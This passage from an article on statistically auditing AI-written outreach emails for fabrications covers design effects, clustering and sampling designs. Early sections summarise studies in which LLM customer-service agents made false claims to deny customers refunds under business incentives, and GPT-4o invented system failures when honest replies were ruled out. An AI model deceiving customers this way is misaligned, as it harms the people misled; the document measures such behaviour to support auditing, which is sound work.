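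These results show that a short passage in a shared prompt can greatly change the error rate. They are weaker evidence that errors concentrate in a few prompts. Xu and colleagues wrote 110 of their tasks by hand and expanded each into ten variants with different details, much as a template produces messages. GPT 5.6-Sol's 36.8% is an average over 55 of these groups. It could mean that about 20 groups failed every time, which would correspond to a few bad templates, or that every group failed about a third of the time, which would correspond to many mediocre ones.

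*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a prompt has a characteristic rate. In the study, 18 models acted as customer-service agents in 112 cases. In 64 of these, the customer was entitled to something, such as a refund, that the company would rather not give. Before each conversation, the model had to show that it knew what the customer was owed. It then worked under one of three prompts. Under an honest control prompt, no model listed made false claims in more than 2.1% of conversations. Under a prompt that gave a business incentive but never mentioned lying, models made false claims in about 24–25% of conversations on average. Under a prompt that explicitly instructed them to deny the customer's claim, they did so in about 69%.

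The researchers reran three models in all eight areas of customer service, which gave 24 combinations per prompt. With the explicit instruction, 22 of the 24 produced the same rate both times. With the incentive alone, the two runs differed by an average of 9 points. This is decent evidence that the rate depends on the prompt and the model, not just on luck. But each combination had only eight scored cases, and two runs are likely to agree when the rate is near 0% or 100%.

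The controls also can't show how low a sound template's rate of false claims might be. Each model had at most 192 scored conversations under the honest prompt, so a single false claim meant a rate of at least 0.5%. The study could not have distinguished a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000.

Under the same incentive, GPT-5.5 made no false claims, while DeepSeek V4-Pro made them in about 53% of conversations. If this carries over to outreach, a company that switches models could turn several good templates bad on the same day. The error count would then be even less predictable than the calculation with one bad template suggests.

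Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied instructions that no honest reply can satisfy. They had GPT-4o play a bank employee whose customer wanted billing information that the rules made unavailable, then removed the honest options one at a time. At the four mildest levels, where GPT-4o could still redirect the customer or admit to being an AI, it fabricated nothing in 360 turns. At a stricter level, with the billing data gone and admissions ruled out, it blamed a slow hand-off between two computer systems that its prompt never mentioned.

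The researchers ran eight sessions of 60 turns at two of the stricter levels. GPT-4o fabricated in six of them, in anywhere from 1 to 30 turns, and never in the other two. The clean sessions had the same constraints, so an impossible instruction makes fabrication likely but not certain. The fabrications started no earlier than turn 11, which weakens the comparison with a sales email that a model writes in one go. The evidence also comes from a single, older model.

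An auditor can learn more from what GPT-4o invented. In five divisions of the imaginary bank, it acknowledged the request, blamed a particular system and promised the problem would be resolved. The billing agent cited a billing module that had timed out, and the HR agent cited a payroll database. A single bad outreach template could similarly produce thousands of invented customers, each suited to its recipient's trade. A search for one false name would find only a fraction of them.

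At one of the stricter levels, the compliance officer was the only one of the five that did not fabricate. Because its manner was formal, it had an honest alternative to fabricating, which was to say that it was not authorised to comment. A template could also provide an honest alternative by telling the model to leave out the customer sentence if the field is blank.

### A false sender

The sender can also be fake. In July 2026 a journalist at Futurism received a pitch and then a reminder about a wellness app called RiseGuide from a publicist named June Barton. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the app was real but the publicist was not. Her photograph carried the watermark of a website that generates faces, and the web domain in her address redirected to a British firm called Movchan Agency. RiseGuide's founder said he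 hadn't known about the practice.

Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports more than a dozen invented publicists. The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, said spam filters had begun to treat the agency's own domain as suspicious, so as a stopgap it bought domains that already had a sending history. The mailboxes came with names and pictures from the vendor. By her account, a purchase put a false identity on every message from those mailboxes. The practice may have gone on longer than she suggested, since she dated the trouble to a few months earlier and journalists found pitches from 2025. One of these journalists found dozens of pitches in her inbox.

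Every message sent under an invented name contains a fabrication, however accurate the rest of the text is. An auditor who checked only the claims about the app could pass all of these messages. Grouping them by wording wouldn't help much, because the same publicist could pitch several clients in different words. The auditor would need to group them by sender and check each name once against the agency's staff list.

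*Named* (Waugh, 2026) lists more than 50 apparently fake experts who had featured over 1,000 times in the British press, or about 20 times each. Those are published appearances, so the number of pitches behind them could be much larger.

### One fault or 18,000

An engineer may count the bad template in the example as one fault, while a lawyer may count 18,000, one for each recipient. Each message gave someone a false reason to buy, and the wrong to that person is no smaller because thousands of others received the same sentence.

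Legal penalties can also apply per message. According to the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, each email that violates the CAN-SPAM Act, the US law on commercial email, can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. The maximum penalty for 18,000 emails would be about $956 million. The Act may not apply to an invented customer, because its main requirements concern things like accurate sender details, honest subject lines and a way to unsubscribe. The FTC notes that misleading claims about products may instead fall under laws against deceptive advertising. A false name in the "From" line is closer to what the Act covers, because that line has to identify the person or business that initiated the message.

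The engineer counts errors by the repairs they need. One edit to the template stops all further false messages from it, while the 498 other fabrications might need many separate investigations. Counting messages can also be unfair to the people who write templates. If two of them make the same mistake, one in a template for 500 recipients and the other in a template for 20,000, the second writer looks 40 times worse because of a mailing list that someone else may have chosen.

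But a count of faults treats those two templates as equally bad, which is hard to defend to the people who received the messages. Faults are also harder to count than messages, because counting them requires a theory of what caused the errors. The Movchan case could be one fault (the decision to buy mailboxes), more than a dozen (the invented publicists) or as many as there were messages. The 498 scattered fabrications in the example could be 498 faults or a single one, a model that occasionally invents things.

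An audit should report both counts. In the example, 18,498 of 5,000,000 messages contained a fabrication, and 18,000 of these came from 1 of 2,110 templates. The rate without that template, 0.01%, is also useful. A manager who saw only the overall rate of 0.37% might order a review of every template, when correcting one would prevent nearly all the errors. If the audit reported only that one template in 2,110 was bad, the manager might not treat it as urgent.

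## When near-duplicate messages reduce what a sample tells you

Suppose a simple random sample of 1,000 messages contains four fabrications, all from one template. These could be seen as one fault found four times, in which case the sample provides far less information than 1,000 unrelated messages would. Survey researchers routinely adjust for this kind of repetition, and people who test language models have begun to do so too. Whether the adjustment applies depends on how the auditor drew the messages and what the auditor wants to conclude from them.

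### Correlation, design effect and effective sample size

The *intracluster correlation*, written ρ, is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how much more alike messages in one cluster are than messages from different clusters. Let p be the fabrication rate. Now draw one message at random and a second from the same template, and let d be the probability that both contain a fabrication. Then

ρ = (d − p²) / (p(1 − p))

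ρ is 0 if templates make no difference (d = p²) and 1 if every template is either entirely false or entirely sound (d = p). In the invented example, p is 0.0037 and d is 0.00324, so ρ is about 0.88. If one message contains a fabrication, another message from the same template has an 88% chance of containing one too, compared with 0.37% for a message from anywhere in the log.

The *design effect* is the variance of an estimate under the design used, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. The *effective sample size* is the number of messages read divided by the design effect. If an auditor draws some templates at random from a large number of equal-sized ones, and reads m messages from each, the design effect is

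design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this Kish's formula, after Leslie Kish, and it comes from adding up variances. If each message has variance σ², the sum of m independent messages has variance mσ². A correlation of ρ between messages adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which brings the total to mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 100 templates, 10 messages from each and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8, or 8.2. The 1,000 messages therefore give about as much information as a simple random sample of 122, and the standard error is 2.9 times that of a simple random sample of 1,000. Reading 50 messages from each template would raise the effective sample size only to 124. It cannot exceed 125 (100/0.8) however many messages the auditor reads from each template, so learning much more would require more templates.

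Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that safety tests often use prompts generated from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

### Unequal clusters and few clusters

Kish's formula needs a different m when the auditor reads more messages from some templates than from others, because the heavily read templates contribute many more pairs. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) uses a long-established correction, the size-biased mean, which is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Suppose the auditor reads 5 messages from each of 90 templates and 55 from each of the other 10. The total is still 1,000 and the plain mean is still 10, but the size-biased mean is 32.5. With ρ = 0.8,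 the design effect is 26.2 and the sample is worth 38 messages instead of 122.

With few clusters, the auditor also has a poor estimate of how much clusters differ, and the standard error tends to be too small. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

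Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated texts by authors who each wrote several. Intervals from formulas were accurate only when they used the effective sample size and adjusted the degrees of freedom, which widens the interval when there are few clusters (here, authors). With 10 clusters, a 95% interval would typically extend 2.26 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

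Rare bad templates cause a worse problem, which 50 clusters would not solve. If an auditor draws 100 of the 2,110 templates in the invented example at random, there is a 95% chance of missing the bad one. Ten messages from each sampled template would then probably contain no fabrications. The auditor couldn't estimate ρ from such a sample and would have no sign that the design effect was large.

### Testing the colleague's objection

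Messages from one template are alike, as the ρ of 0.88 shows, but that doesn't make the draws dependent, because independence here depends on how the auditor draws the messages. The colleague's conclusion that the sample provides less information than its size suggests therefore doesn't follow from the messages' similarity.

In a simple random sample from the complete log, the five million messages are fixed and only the draw is random. If the first message drawn contains a fabrication, the chance that the second does too is 18,497 in 4,999,999, practically the same as for the first draw, because the second draw can land anywhere in the log. The chance would be about 90% if the auditor had to stay within the bad template. Spreading the 18,498 fabrications evenly over all the templates wouldn't change the chance of finding four in the sample. The standard error is 0.19 percentage points either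 way, and the design effect is 1.

The auditor can therefore estimate from those four that the log contains 20,000 fabrications, with the usual standard error. The colleague is right that the four reveal only one bad template, but the auditor was estimating the number of messages with fabrications.

The log has to be complete, because an auditor who has logs from only two of ten sending accounts has in effect taken a sample of accounts, and probably not a random one.

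Economists often use *clustered standard errors*, which allow for correlation within clusters. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) similarly argue that researchers should adjust for clustering if they sampled clusters first, or if whole clusters tended to receive the same treatment. Otherwise, they should not adjust, even if doing so would change the standard error.

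They support this with a simulated population of 10 million units in 100 equal clusters. Each unit had a 50% chance of receiving a treatment, which raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the others, so the average effect was zero. They drew a 1% random sample 10,000 times and estimated the effect each time. The ordinary standard errors were about 0.007, and their 95% intervals contained the true value 95.0% of the time. The clustered standard errors were about seven times as large, and their intervals contained it almost every time. An auditor who clustered the standard errors for a random sample like this one would report far more uncertainty than there was.

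Abadie and colleagues describe both standard errors as correct, but for different populations. The clustered ones would be right if the researcher had drawn 100 clusters from a population of, say, 1,000. The researcher can't tell from the data whether those other clusters exist and has to know it from the design of the study. Abadie and colleagues also reject the common advice to use the largest clusters available as a precaution. In an audit, following that advice could mean grouping messages by client or campaign, which might widen the interval unnecessarily.

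The rule about treatments could also matter in an audit. Suppose the company moves half its templates to a new model, and the auditor asks whether the new model fabricates more. One bad template could produce the whole difference. The auditor would need to allow for clustering even with a simple random sample of messages, because the company assigned the model by template.

The earlier figure of 122 also assumes that the 100 templates are a random draw from a large number. If the company has only those 100, reading 10 messages from each covers every template, so sampling error comes only from variation within templates, which is 1 − ρ, or 0.2, of the total. The design effect is then 0.2, and the same 1,000 messages give as much precision as a simple random sample of about 5,000.

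### What the sent messages reveal about future ones

The colleague's objection does hold for conclusions about templates that nobody has written yet. For that purpose, even the complete log is a sample, because it contains only 2,110 of the templates the company's people and software might produce.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes this view of tests for language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen supply, because the aim is to measure a skill and not just the score on those particular questions. Some tests draw their questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage. For these, Miller starts with the ordinary standard error (SE) and adds a term for the pairs within each group:

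clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, n is the number of questions, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. A pair increases the standard error if both scores are on the same side of the average and reduces it if they are on opposite sides. With Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error on the reading test DROP was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which is a design effect of 9.3. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

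Software has made these calculations easier. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements clustered standard errors and other decades-old methods for model evaluations. But the user still has to decide whether the conclusion is about the items in the test or about others like them.

An auditor can use Miller's formula by scoring a message 1 if it contains a fabrication and 0 otherwise. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for simple random samples from the invented log, where the true rate is 0.37%. The last column assumes future templates will come from the same process as the old ones.

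| Messages read | Standard error for the sent messages | Standard error for future messages |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 5,000,000 | 0 | 0.36 |

For forecasting the rate in future messages, 1,000 messages provide about as much information as 220 independent ones, and all five million provide only about as much as 280. Even with the whole log, the standard error of the forecast is almost as large as the rate itself.

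Even the 0.36 is rough, because it rests on a single bad template. If that template had been small instead of medium, the formula would have given about 0.009, even if the company wrote its templates the same way.

Counting templates directly still leaves the rate at which they go bad uncertain. Reading all 5,000,000 messages reveals one bad template in 2,110, but the exact binomial 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 380. If the company writes another 2,110 templates, the expected number of bad ones is between 0.03 and 5.6. If those templates have the same sizes, a bad one produces 2,133 fabrications on average, so the expected number of fabrications from bad templates is between about 50 and 12,000.

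Reading more messages can't narrow this interval, but it would be narrower if the company had written more templates. With 21,100 templates, 10 of them bad, the rate would be the same and the interval would run from about 1 in 4,400 to 1 in 1,150.

The interval assumes that templates are bad independently, each with the same probability. This may well be false. A writer who believes in a customer that doesn't exist could mention that customer in six templates, and people copy templates from each other. A change of model could also affect several templates at once. Shared causes generally make the interval too narrow.

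### Design effects in practice

Żatuchin (2026, *Who Gets Named*) measured a large design effect in a study of how often AI systems recommend a particular person to someone looking for, say, an estate agent in Warsaw. On 24 July 2026, Żatuchin put 120 prompts to four models, five times each, for 2,400 answers. The intracluster correlation within prompts was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

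One comparison in the study paired nine English prompts with their exact translations. The models named a person in 36.7% of answers in English and 15.6% in the local language. If the 360 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in a million. Correcting for clustering raises this probability to about 7 in 100, so Żatuchin does not treat the difference as established.

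The design effect also varied by market, from 2.31 in Poland to 8.86 in the Baltic states, so an auditor shouldn't use a value from another company or even another campaign. Żatuchin did not apply the correction when comparing models. All four models answered every prompt, so comparing them within each prompt removes the shared effect of a prompt that tends to draw out names. An auditor who tests two models on the same templates could gain precision in the same way.

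The correction from 2,400 to 407 makes sense if the 120 prompts represent the many others that buyers might type. It would be too large for estimating the average over only those 120 prompts, for the same reason that the colleague's objection fails for the sent log.

Sometimes a published result doesn't allow any such calculation. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported a test with 328 harmful prompts. According to Kaur, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* also described the result as a count of prompts. But the testers scored 1,640 responses, five for each prompt.

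Four of 328 prompts is a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, however, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives only the lower bound. Kaur notes that in one of the four cases about half of the model's responses were bad, which suggests that the bad responses were clustered.

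An outreach audit could easily make the same mistake. If an auditor reads five messages from each of 328 templates and reports only that four templates "failed", a lawyer can't tell how many recipients got a fabrication. The auditor should report how many templates and messages were in the sample, how many of each had a fabrication, and how many messages came from each template.

Kaur also warns against putting an effective sample size into the formula for an exact interval, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials and the design effect only corrects a variance.

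The usual correction can also mislead when the company estimates a cutoff. Suppose its software scores each message for suspicious wording, and the company wants people to check the highest-scoring 10%. It estimates the cutoff from a sample, so the share of all messages below the cutoff varies from sample to sample. Noonan proves that, in large samples with equal clusters, correlation multiplies the variance of that share by the factor in Kish's formula. But ρ in that formula has to measure whether messages in a cluster fall on the same side of the cutoff, which can differ greatly from how similar their scores are.

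In one of Noonan's examples, each cluster has two scores between 0 and 1. Half the time the scores are equal, and half the time they add up to 1, such as 0.95 and 0.05. The correlation between the scores is zero, so an analyst who used it would make no correction. But at a cutoff that 90% of scores fall below, the correlation between which side of the cutoff each score falls on is 0.44, and the variance is 44% higher than for independent scores.

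The right ρ can also change with the cutoff, so a data set doesn't have a single effective sample size. Noonan drew whole documents from a collection of 946 until each sample held about 1,000 sentences. A sample was worth about 217 independent sentences for estimating a cutoff at the median score, and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile.

Even with the right kind of correlation, putting one average value into the formula can give a wrong answer. In a data set of 25,028 rows from 500 questions, the formula predicted that clustering would multiply the standard deviation by 5.55. When Noonan repeatedly resampled whole questions, the measured factor was only 4.46. Noonan's explanation is that larger clusters tended to have lower scores, whereas the formula assumes that size and score are unrelated. In a synthetic version where they were unrelated, the prediction was within about 2% of the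 measured value. This supports the explanation, though Noonan doesn't claim that it is the only cause.

Something similar happens with the invented log, even though its outcome is just yes or no. For a random sample of 1,000 messages and a conclusion about future templates, Kish's formula with the size-biased mean and a ρ of 0.88 gives a design effect of about 16. Miller's formula, which adds up the actual pairs, gives about 4.5. That ρ is too high for most of the pairs, because 91% of them come from the ten large templates, which are all sound. An auditor who needs a forecast should therefore calculate from the pairs, or resample whole templates as Noonan did with questions, though neither method can make up for having seen only one bad template.

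## Sampling messages, sampling templates, or both

An auditor with time to read about 2,100 messages could spread them over the whole log, concentrate them on 100 templates, or take one from every template. There are four basic designs:

- In a simple random sample of messages, the auditor ignores the templates.
- In an equal-probability sample of templates, every template has the same chance of selection, whatever its size. The auditor then reads some messages from each template drawn.
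- In a sample of templates in proportion to sends, a template used for 200,000 messages has 400 times the chance of one used for 500. The auditor again reads some messages from each template drawn.
- With one read per template, the auditor draws one message at random from every template.

Drawing templates first and then messages within them is *two-stage sampling*.

### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

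Some of these designs give messages unequal chances of selection. When auditors read one message per template, a message from a small template might have a 1 in 500 chance and a message from a large one a 1 in 200,000 chance. This makes the share of fabrications in the sample a poor estimate of the share in the log. Weighting each message by the inverse of its selection probability corrects this, so a message with a 1 in 500 chance counts as 500 messages.

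The same rule applies when the auditor samples whole templates. Suppose a log has three templates and 1,000 messages, of which 100 contain a fabrication. The auditor draws one template, reads all its messages and divides the number that contain a fabrication by the template's chance of selection.

| Template | Messages | Fabrications | Estimate if each has a 1/3 chance | Estimate if chances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 |
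|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| B | 300 | 36 | 108 | 120 |
| C | 600 | 54 | 162 | 90 |

Both methods are unbiased. With equal chances, the average estimate is (30 + 108 + 162)/3, or 100. With chances proportional to size, it is 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 120 + 0.6 × 90, also 100. But the standard deviation is 54 with equal chances and 13 with proportional ones.

Penn State's course notes *Unequal Probability Sampling* explain why. If the quantity being counted were exactly proportional to the selection probability, every possible sample would give the right total and the variance would be zero. Here the three fabrication rates are 10%, 12% and 9%, so the counts are nearly proportional to template size. If the smallest template instead had 90 of the 100 fabrications and the other two had 4 and 6, the estimates from proportional sampling would be 900, 13 and 10, with a standard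 deviation of 267. Selecting templates with equal probability would give a standard deviation of 120. Sampling in proportion to size therefore helps when fabrication counts are roughly proportional to template size, but it can hurt when a small template has a high fabrication rate.

When the auditor draws several templates, there are two standard ways to combine them. The *Hansen-Hurwitz estimator* is for draws with replacement, where the same template can come up more than once. If z_i is the chance of drawing template i on each draw, y_i is its number of fabrications and k is the number of draws, then

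estimated total = (1/k) Σ y_i / z_i

where the sum counts a template each time it comes up. The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator* works with or without replacement. It uses π_i, the chance that template i is in the sample at all, and counts each template once:

estimated total = Σ y_i / π_i

It is unbiased because template i adds y_i/π_i with probability π_i, which averages out to y_i.

Suppose the auditor makes two proportional draws from the original three templates and gets B and C. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is (120 + 90)/2, or 105. For Horvitz-Thompson, B's chance of being in the sample is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and C's is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, so the estimate is 36/0.51 + 54/0.84, or 135. If C comes up twice, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is 90 and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 64. Horvitz-Thompson does worse here because its estimate drops whenever a template repeats. In a similar example with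 three farms, Penn State finds a variance of 146 for Horvitz-Thompson and 35 for Hansen-Hurwitz, but gives no general rule for choosing between them.

Drawing without replacement avoids the repeats. Hartley and Rao (1962), in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*, derived the variance for one such procedure and showed that it was lower than with replacement. People sometimes mix the methods. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes drawing online content in proportion to size without replacement, having language models label it, and then applying the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. This should do little harm if the sample is a small part of the population, since the two kinds of draw hardly differ in that case.

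### The four designs on the invented log

Let N be the number of messages in the log, n_t the number from template t, and f_t the share of fabrications among the messages the auditor reads from template t. The estimators for the total are:

| Design | Estimated number of messages with a fabrication |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample of n messages | N × (fabrications found / n) |
| k templates with equal probability | (number of templates / k) × Σ n_t f_t |
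| k templates in proportion to sends, with replacement | N × (average of f_t over the k draws) |
| One read per template | Σ n_t f_t, where each f_t is 0 or 1 |

When templates are sampled in proportion to sends, the estimator is simple because the template sizes cancel. A larger template is more likely to be sampled, but each of its messages is then less likely to be read. If the auditor reads the same number of messages each time a template is drawn, every message in the log has the same chance of being read.

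The next table compares the designs at almost equal effort. The two-stage designs take 21 messages from each of 100 templates, or 2,100 in all, and the others take 2,110. The columns on finding a bad template give the chance of reading at least one of its fabrications if 90% of its messages contain one. The standard deviation is for the example as given, where the bad template is medium and the true total is 18,498.

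| Design | Finds a bad template with 20,000 messages | Finds a bad template with 500 messages | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | 99.95% | 17% | 6,600 |
| Templates with equal probability | 4.7% | 4.7% | 81,000 |
| Templates in proportion to sends | 33% | 1% | 28,500 |
| One read per template | 90% | 90% | 8,900 |

The equal-probability sample of templates estimates total fabrications poorly. In about 95% of audits, the sample misses the bad template and the estimate is usually zero. In the other 5%, the auditor multiplies about 18,000 fabrications by 21.1 and gets roughly 380,000. Even reading every message from the 100 templates would barely help. The design is better suited to estimating the share of templates that are bad, since it weights templates equally, but 100 templates are too few when only one in 2,110 is bad.

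Sampling in proportion to sends is better, but its design effect of about 18 makes it much less precise than the simple random sample. If the auditor made 2,110 draws and read one message per draw, the result would be a simple random sample with replacement.

Two-stage sampling can still make sense when each new template takes time to set up. Suppose a reader needs ten minutes to find the files behind a template and one minute to check each message. Reading one message per template would take 387 hours. The simple random sample would involve about 490 templates and take 117 hours, while either two-stage design would take at most 52 hours. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) gives a method for choosing selection probabilities that minimise the variance at a fixed cost. But with one template dominating the errors, an auditor who saves time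 by visiting fewer templates runs a large risk of missing it.

A simple random sample contains few errors to learn from. Here the auditor would expect about eight fabrications in 2,110 messages. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes the same problem at YouTube, where a uniform sample of videos gave unbiased estimates but usually contained too few violations for the estimates to be accurate. YouTube's analysts instead used importance sampling, which gives some items a higher chance of selection and then weights the results to correct for it. To do this, an auditor would need some idea, before reading the messages, of where fabrications are more likely.

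### What one read per template can and can't estimate

Reading one message per template is usually more accurate than you would expect from its standard deviation of 8,900. In about 89% of audits, the estimate falls within 3,000 of the true total, because the reader finds a fabrication in the bad template and counts it as 20,000. With the simple random sample, only about 40% of estimates come that close. The larger standard deviation comes from occasional large errors. In one audit in ten, the single message from the bad template is clean, and the estimate is usually close to zero. In one audit in a thousand, the reader finds one of the few fabrications in a large template and counts it as 200,000.

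The ten large templates contain only 200 of the 18,498 fabrications but contribute half the variance. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* proposes raising very small inclusion probabilities in the calculation, which limits the largest weights. This can reduce the average squared error but introduces some bias. If the auditor can do a few more readings, taking extra messages from the ten large templates seems better. Reading ten messages from each would cut their contribution to the variance by 90% and add only 90 readings.

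An auditor who reads only one message per template also can't measure how much messages vary within a template, so the sample gives no direct estimate of its own standard error. A common workaround is to pair similar templates and treat the two readings as if they came from a single template, which tends to overstate the error. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which sets rules for auditing the European Union's regional funds, requires at least three items from each part of the population that auditors sample separately. Applying that rule to templates would require 6,330 readings.

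The one message from each template also has to be chosen at random. The FRC's *Thematic Review*, from the UK's audit regulator, lists sampling separately from selecting specific items. A reader who picks the most suspicious message in each template may well find more fabrications, but the auditor can't weight those messages, just as they can't weight messages that drew complaints.

### Monetary unit sampling

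Financial auditors have long used a version of sampling in proportion to size, called *monetary unit sampling*. They treat an account as a line of euros, choose a random starting point and then take, say, every 50,000th euro. They check the invoice that each selected euro belongs to. An invoice for €5,000 has a 10% chance of being selected, and one for €50,000 or more is certain to be selected.

The European Commission requires auditors who use this method to check every item above the interval, then calculate a new interval for the rest. It also lets them check a random subsample of a selected item, such as some of the invoices in a large project, if they can project the errors to the whole item.

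An outreach auditor can do the same with messages in place of euros. With 100 templates to select, the interval is 50,000 messages, so the sample includes all ten large templates. The other 90 selections come from the remaining 3,000,000 messages, at an interval of about 33,000. Each medium template then has a 60% chance of selection, compared with 33% when the auditor samples with replacement and can draw the same large template more than once. At 21 readings per template, the standard deviation of the total falls from 28,500 to about 15,000 with no extra reading, but that is still more than twice the figure for the simple random sample. A small template has only a 1.5% chance of selection.

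That low chance matters less to a financial auditor, who is looking for misstated amounts. An entirely false €500 invoice can overstate the account by at most €500. Similarly, a template used for 500 messages can add at most 500 to the error count. But a manager who wants a list of bad templates still needs to find the small ones, and the writer of a small template may later reuse its false sentence in a larger one.

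PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US audit regulator's standard on sampling, suggests another way to decide which templates must be in the sample. It calls for auditors to examine items individually if they can't justify the risk of sampling them, for example because one item's errors could equal or exceed the total the auditor can tolerate. If a company could tolerate 5,000 fabricated messages, any one of the 110 large and medium templates could exceed that limit by itself. The auditor should then read some messages from each of the 110 instead of leaving to chance which templates are included.

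### A template that fabricates only sometimes

One read per template works well in the example because 90% of the bad template's messages contain a fabrication. If the model instead invented a customer only when the field for the recipient's trade was empty, which happens in 3% of messages, a single reading would miss the problem 97% of the time. The chance of seeing no fabrication in m readings is about 0.97^m, which first falls below 5% at m = 99. Reading 99 messages from each of the 2,110 templates would mean reading 208,890 messages, or about 1.7 years of work for one reader.

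With 2,110 readings, the chances of finding at least one of the template's fabrications are:

| Template | Its fabrications | Simple random sample | One read per template |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 messages, 90% fabricated | 450 | 17% | 90% |
| 20,000 messages, 90% fabricated | 18,000 | 99.95% | 90% |
| 500 messages, 3% fabricated | 15 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 20,000 messages, 3% fabricated | 600 | 22% | 3% |
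| 200,000 messages, 3% fabricated | 6,000 | 92% | 3% |

In a simple random sample, the chance of finding a faulty template depends only on how many fabrications it produced, whereas with one read per template it depends only on the template's fabrication rate. Reading one message per template is therefore good at finding little-used templates that are nearly always wrong and poor at finding heavily used ones that are occasionally wrong, even though the heavily used ones can do more damage.

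If the log stores the resolved prompts, software can search them for empty fields. The auditor could then draw a message whose prompt had an empty field, and reading that one message would reveal the problem. This works only for causes that someone has thought to search for.

### Splitting the reading between two aims

Estimating the total and finding bad templates call for different samples. The total depends most on the templates with the most messages, but listing the bad templates requires reading some messages from every template. A textbook chapter also titled *Unequal probability sampling* notes more generally that selection probabilities that are best for one quantity may be far from best for another, and calls this a major problem for surveys with several purposes.

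Financial auditors sometimes use one sample for two tests. The PCAOB says such a sample should be as large as the larger of the two samples the tests would need separately. That works if both tests would select items in the same way. Here the two aims call for different selections of messages, so even a larger sample designed for one aim may serve the other badly.

With a budget of 4,000 readings, the auditor could draw two separate samples, one with a message from each of the 2,110 templates and the other a simple random sample of 1,890 messages to estimate the total. Or the auditor could read one message from each of the 2,000 small templates and divide the remaining 2,000 readings among the other templates in proportion to sends, which gives 100 to each large template and 10 to each medium one. The table compares these designs with two others aimed mainly at estimating the total.

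| Use of 4,000 readings | Standard deviation of the total | Finds a bad template with 500 messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | 4,800 | 30% |
| All templates in proportion to sends (160 per large, 16 per medium, one from each of 800 small) | 1,700 | 36% |
| One per template, plus a random sample of 1,890 | 7,000 | 92% |
| One per small template, the rest in proportion to sends | 2,100 | 90% |

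Dividing the readings among templates in proportion to their size estimates the total well because the estimate no longer depends on how many messages from the bad template happen to be in the sample. Zhu (2023) shows in lecture notes that this removes the variance from differences between groups, and describes it as almost always better than a simple random sample.

The combined design in the last row looks like the best compromise for this log. Compared with allocating all the readings in proportion to sends, it raises the standard deviation by about 400 messages but more than doubles the chance of finding a bad small template. Reading 100 messages from each large template also gives a 95% chance of detecting a large template with fabrications in 3% of its messages.

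The combined design's advantage over a simple random sample of 4,000 depends on the errors being concentrated. If every template had a fabrication rate of 0.37%, its standard deviation would be about 5,600, compared with 4,800 for the simple random sample. The separate random sample's error is also easy to calculate and doesn't depend on how the auditor grouped the messages. An auditor who distrusts the template identifiers, or who expects a court to examine the total, might reasonably accept the higher standard deviation of two separate samples.

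The two samples need separate calculations. If the auditor pooled all 4,000 messages and treated them as one simple random sample, the small templates would get far too much weight, and the estimated total would average about 10,100 instead of 18,498.

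## Stratifying by campaign and risk score

Reading a fixed number of messages from every template is a form of *stratified sampling*. Before sampling, the auditor divides the log into parts called *strata*, then draws a separate random sample from each. An auditor who distrusts the template identifiers, or finds 2,110 separate samples impractical, could use broader strata than templates, such as all messages for one client or all messages with an empty source field.

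If stratum h contains N_h messages, and the auditor reads n_h of them and finds x_h with a fabrication, then

estimated total = Σ N_h × (x_h / n_h)

Suppose an auditor reads 258 messages from a high-risk stratum of 100,000 and finds 42 fabrications, then reads 742 from a low-risk stratum of 4,900,000 and finds none. The estimated total across both strata is 100,000 × 42/258, or about 16,300 fabrications.

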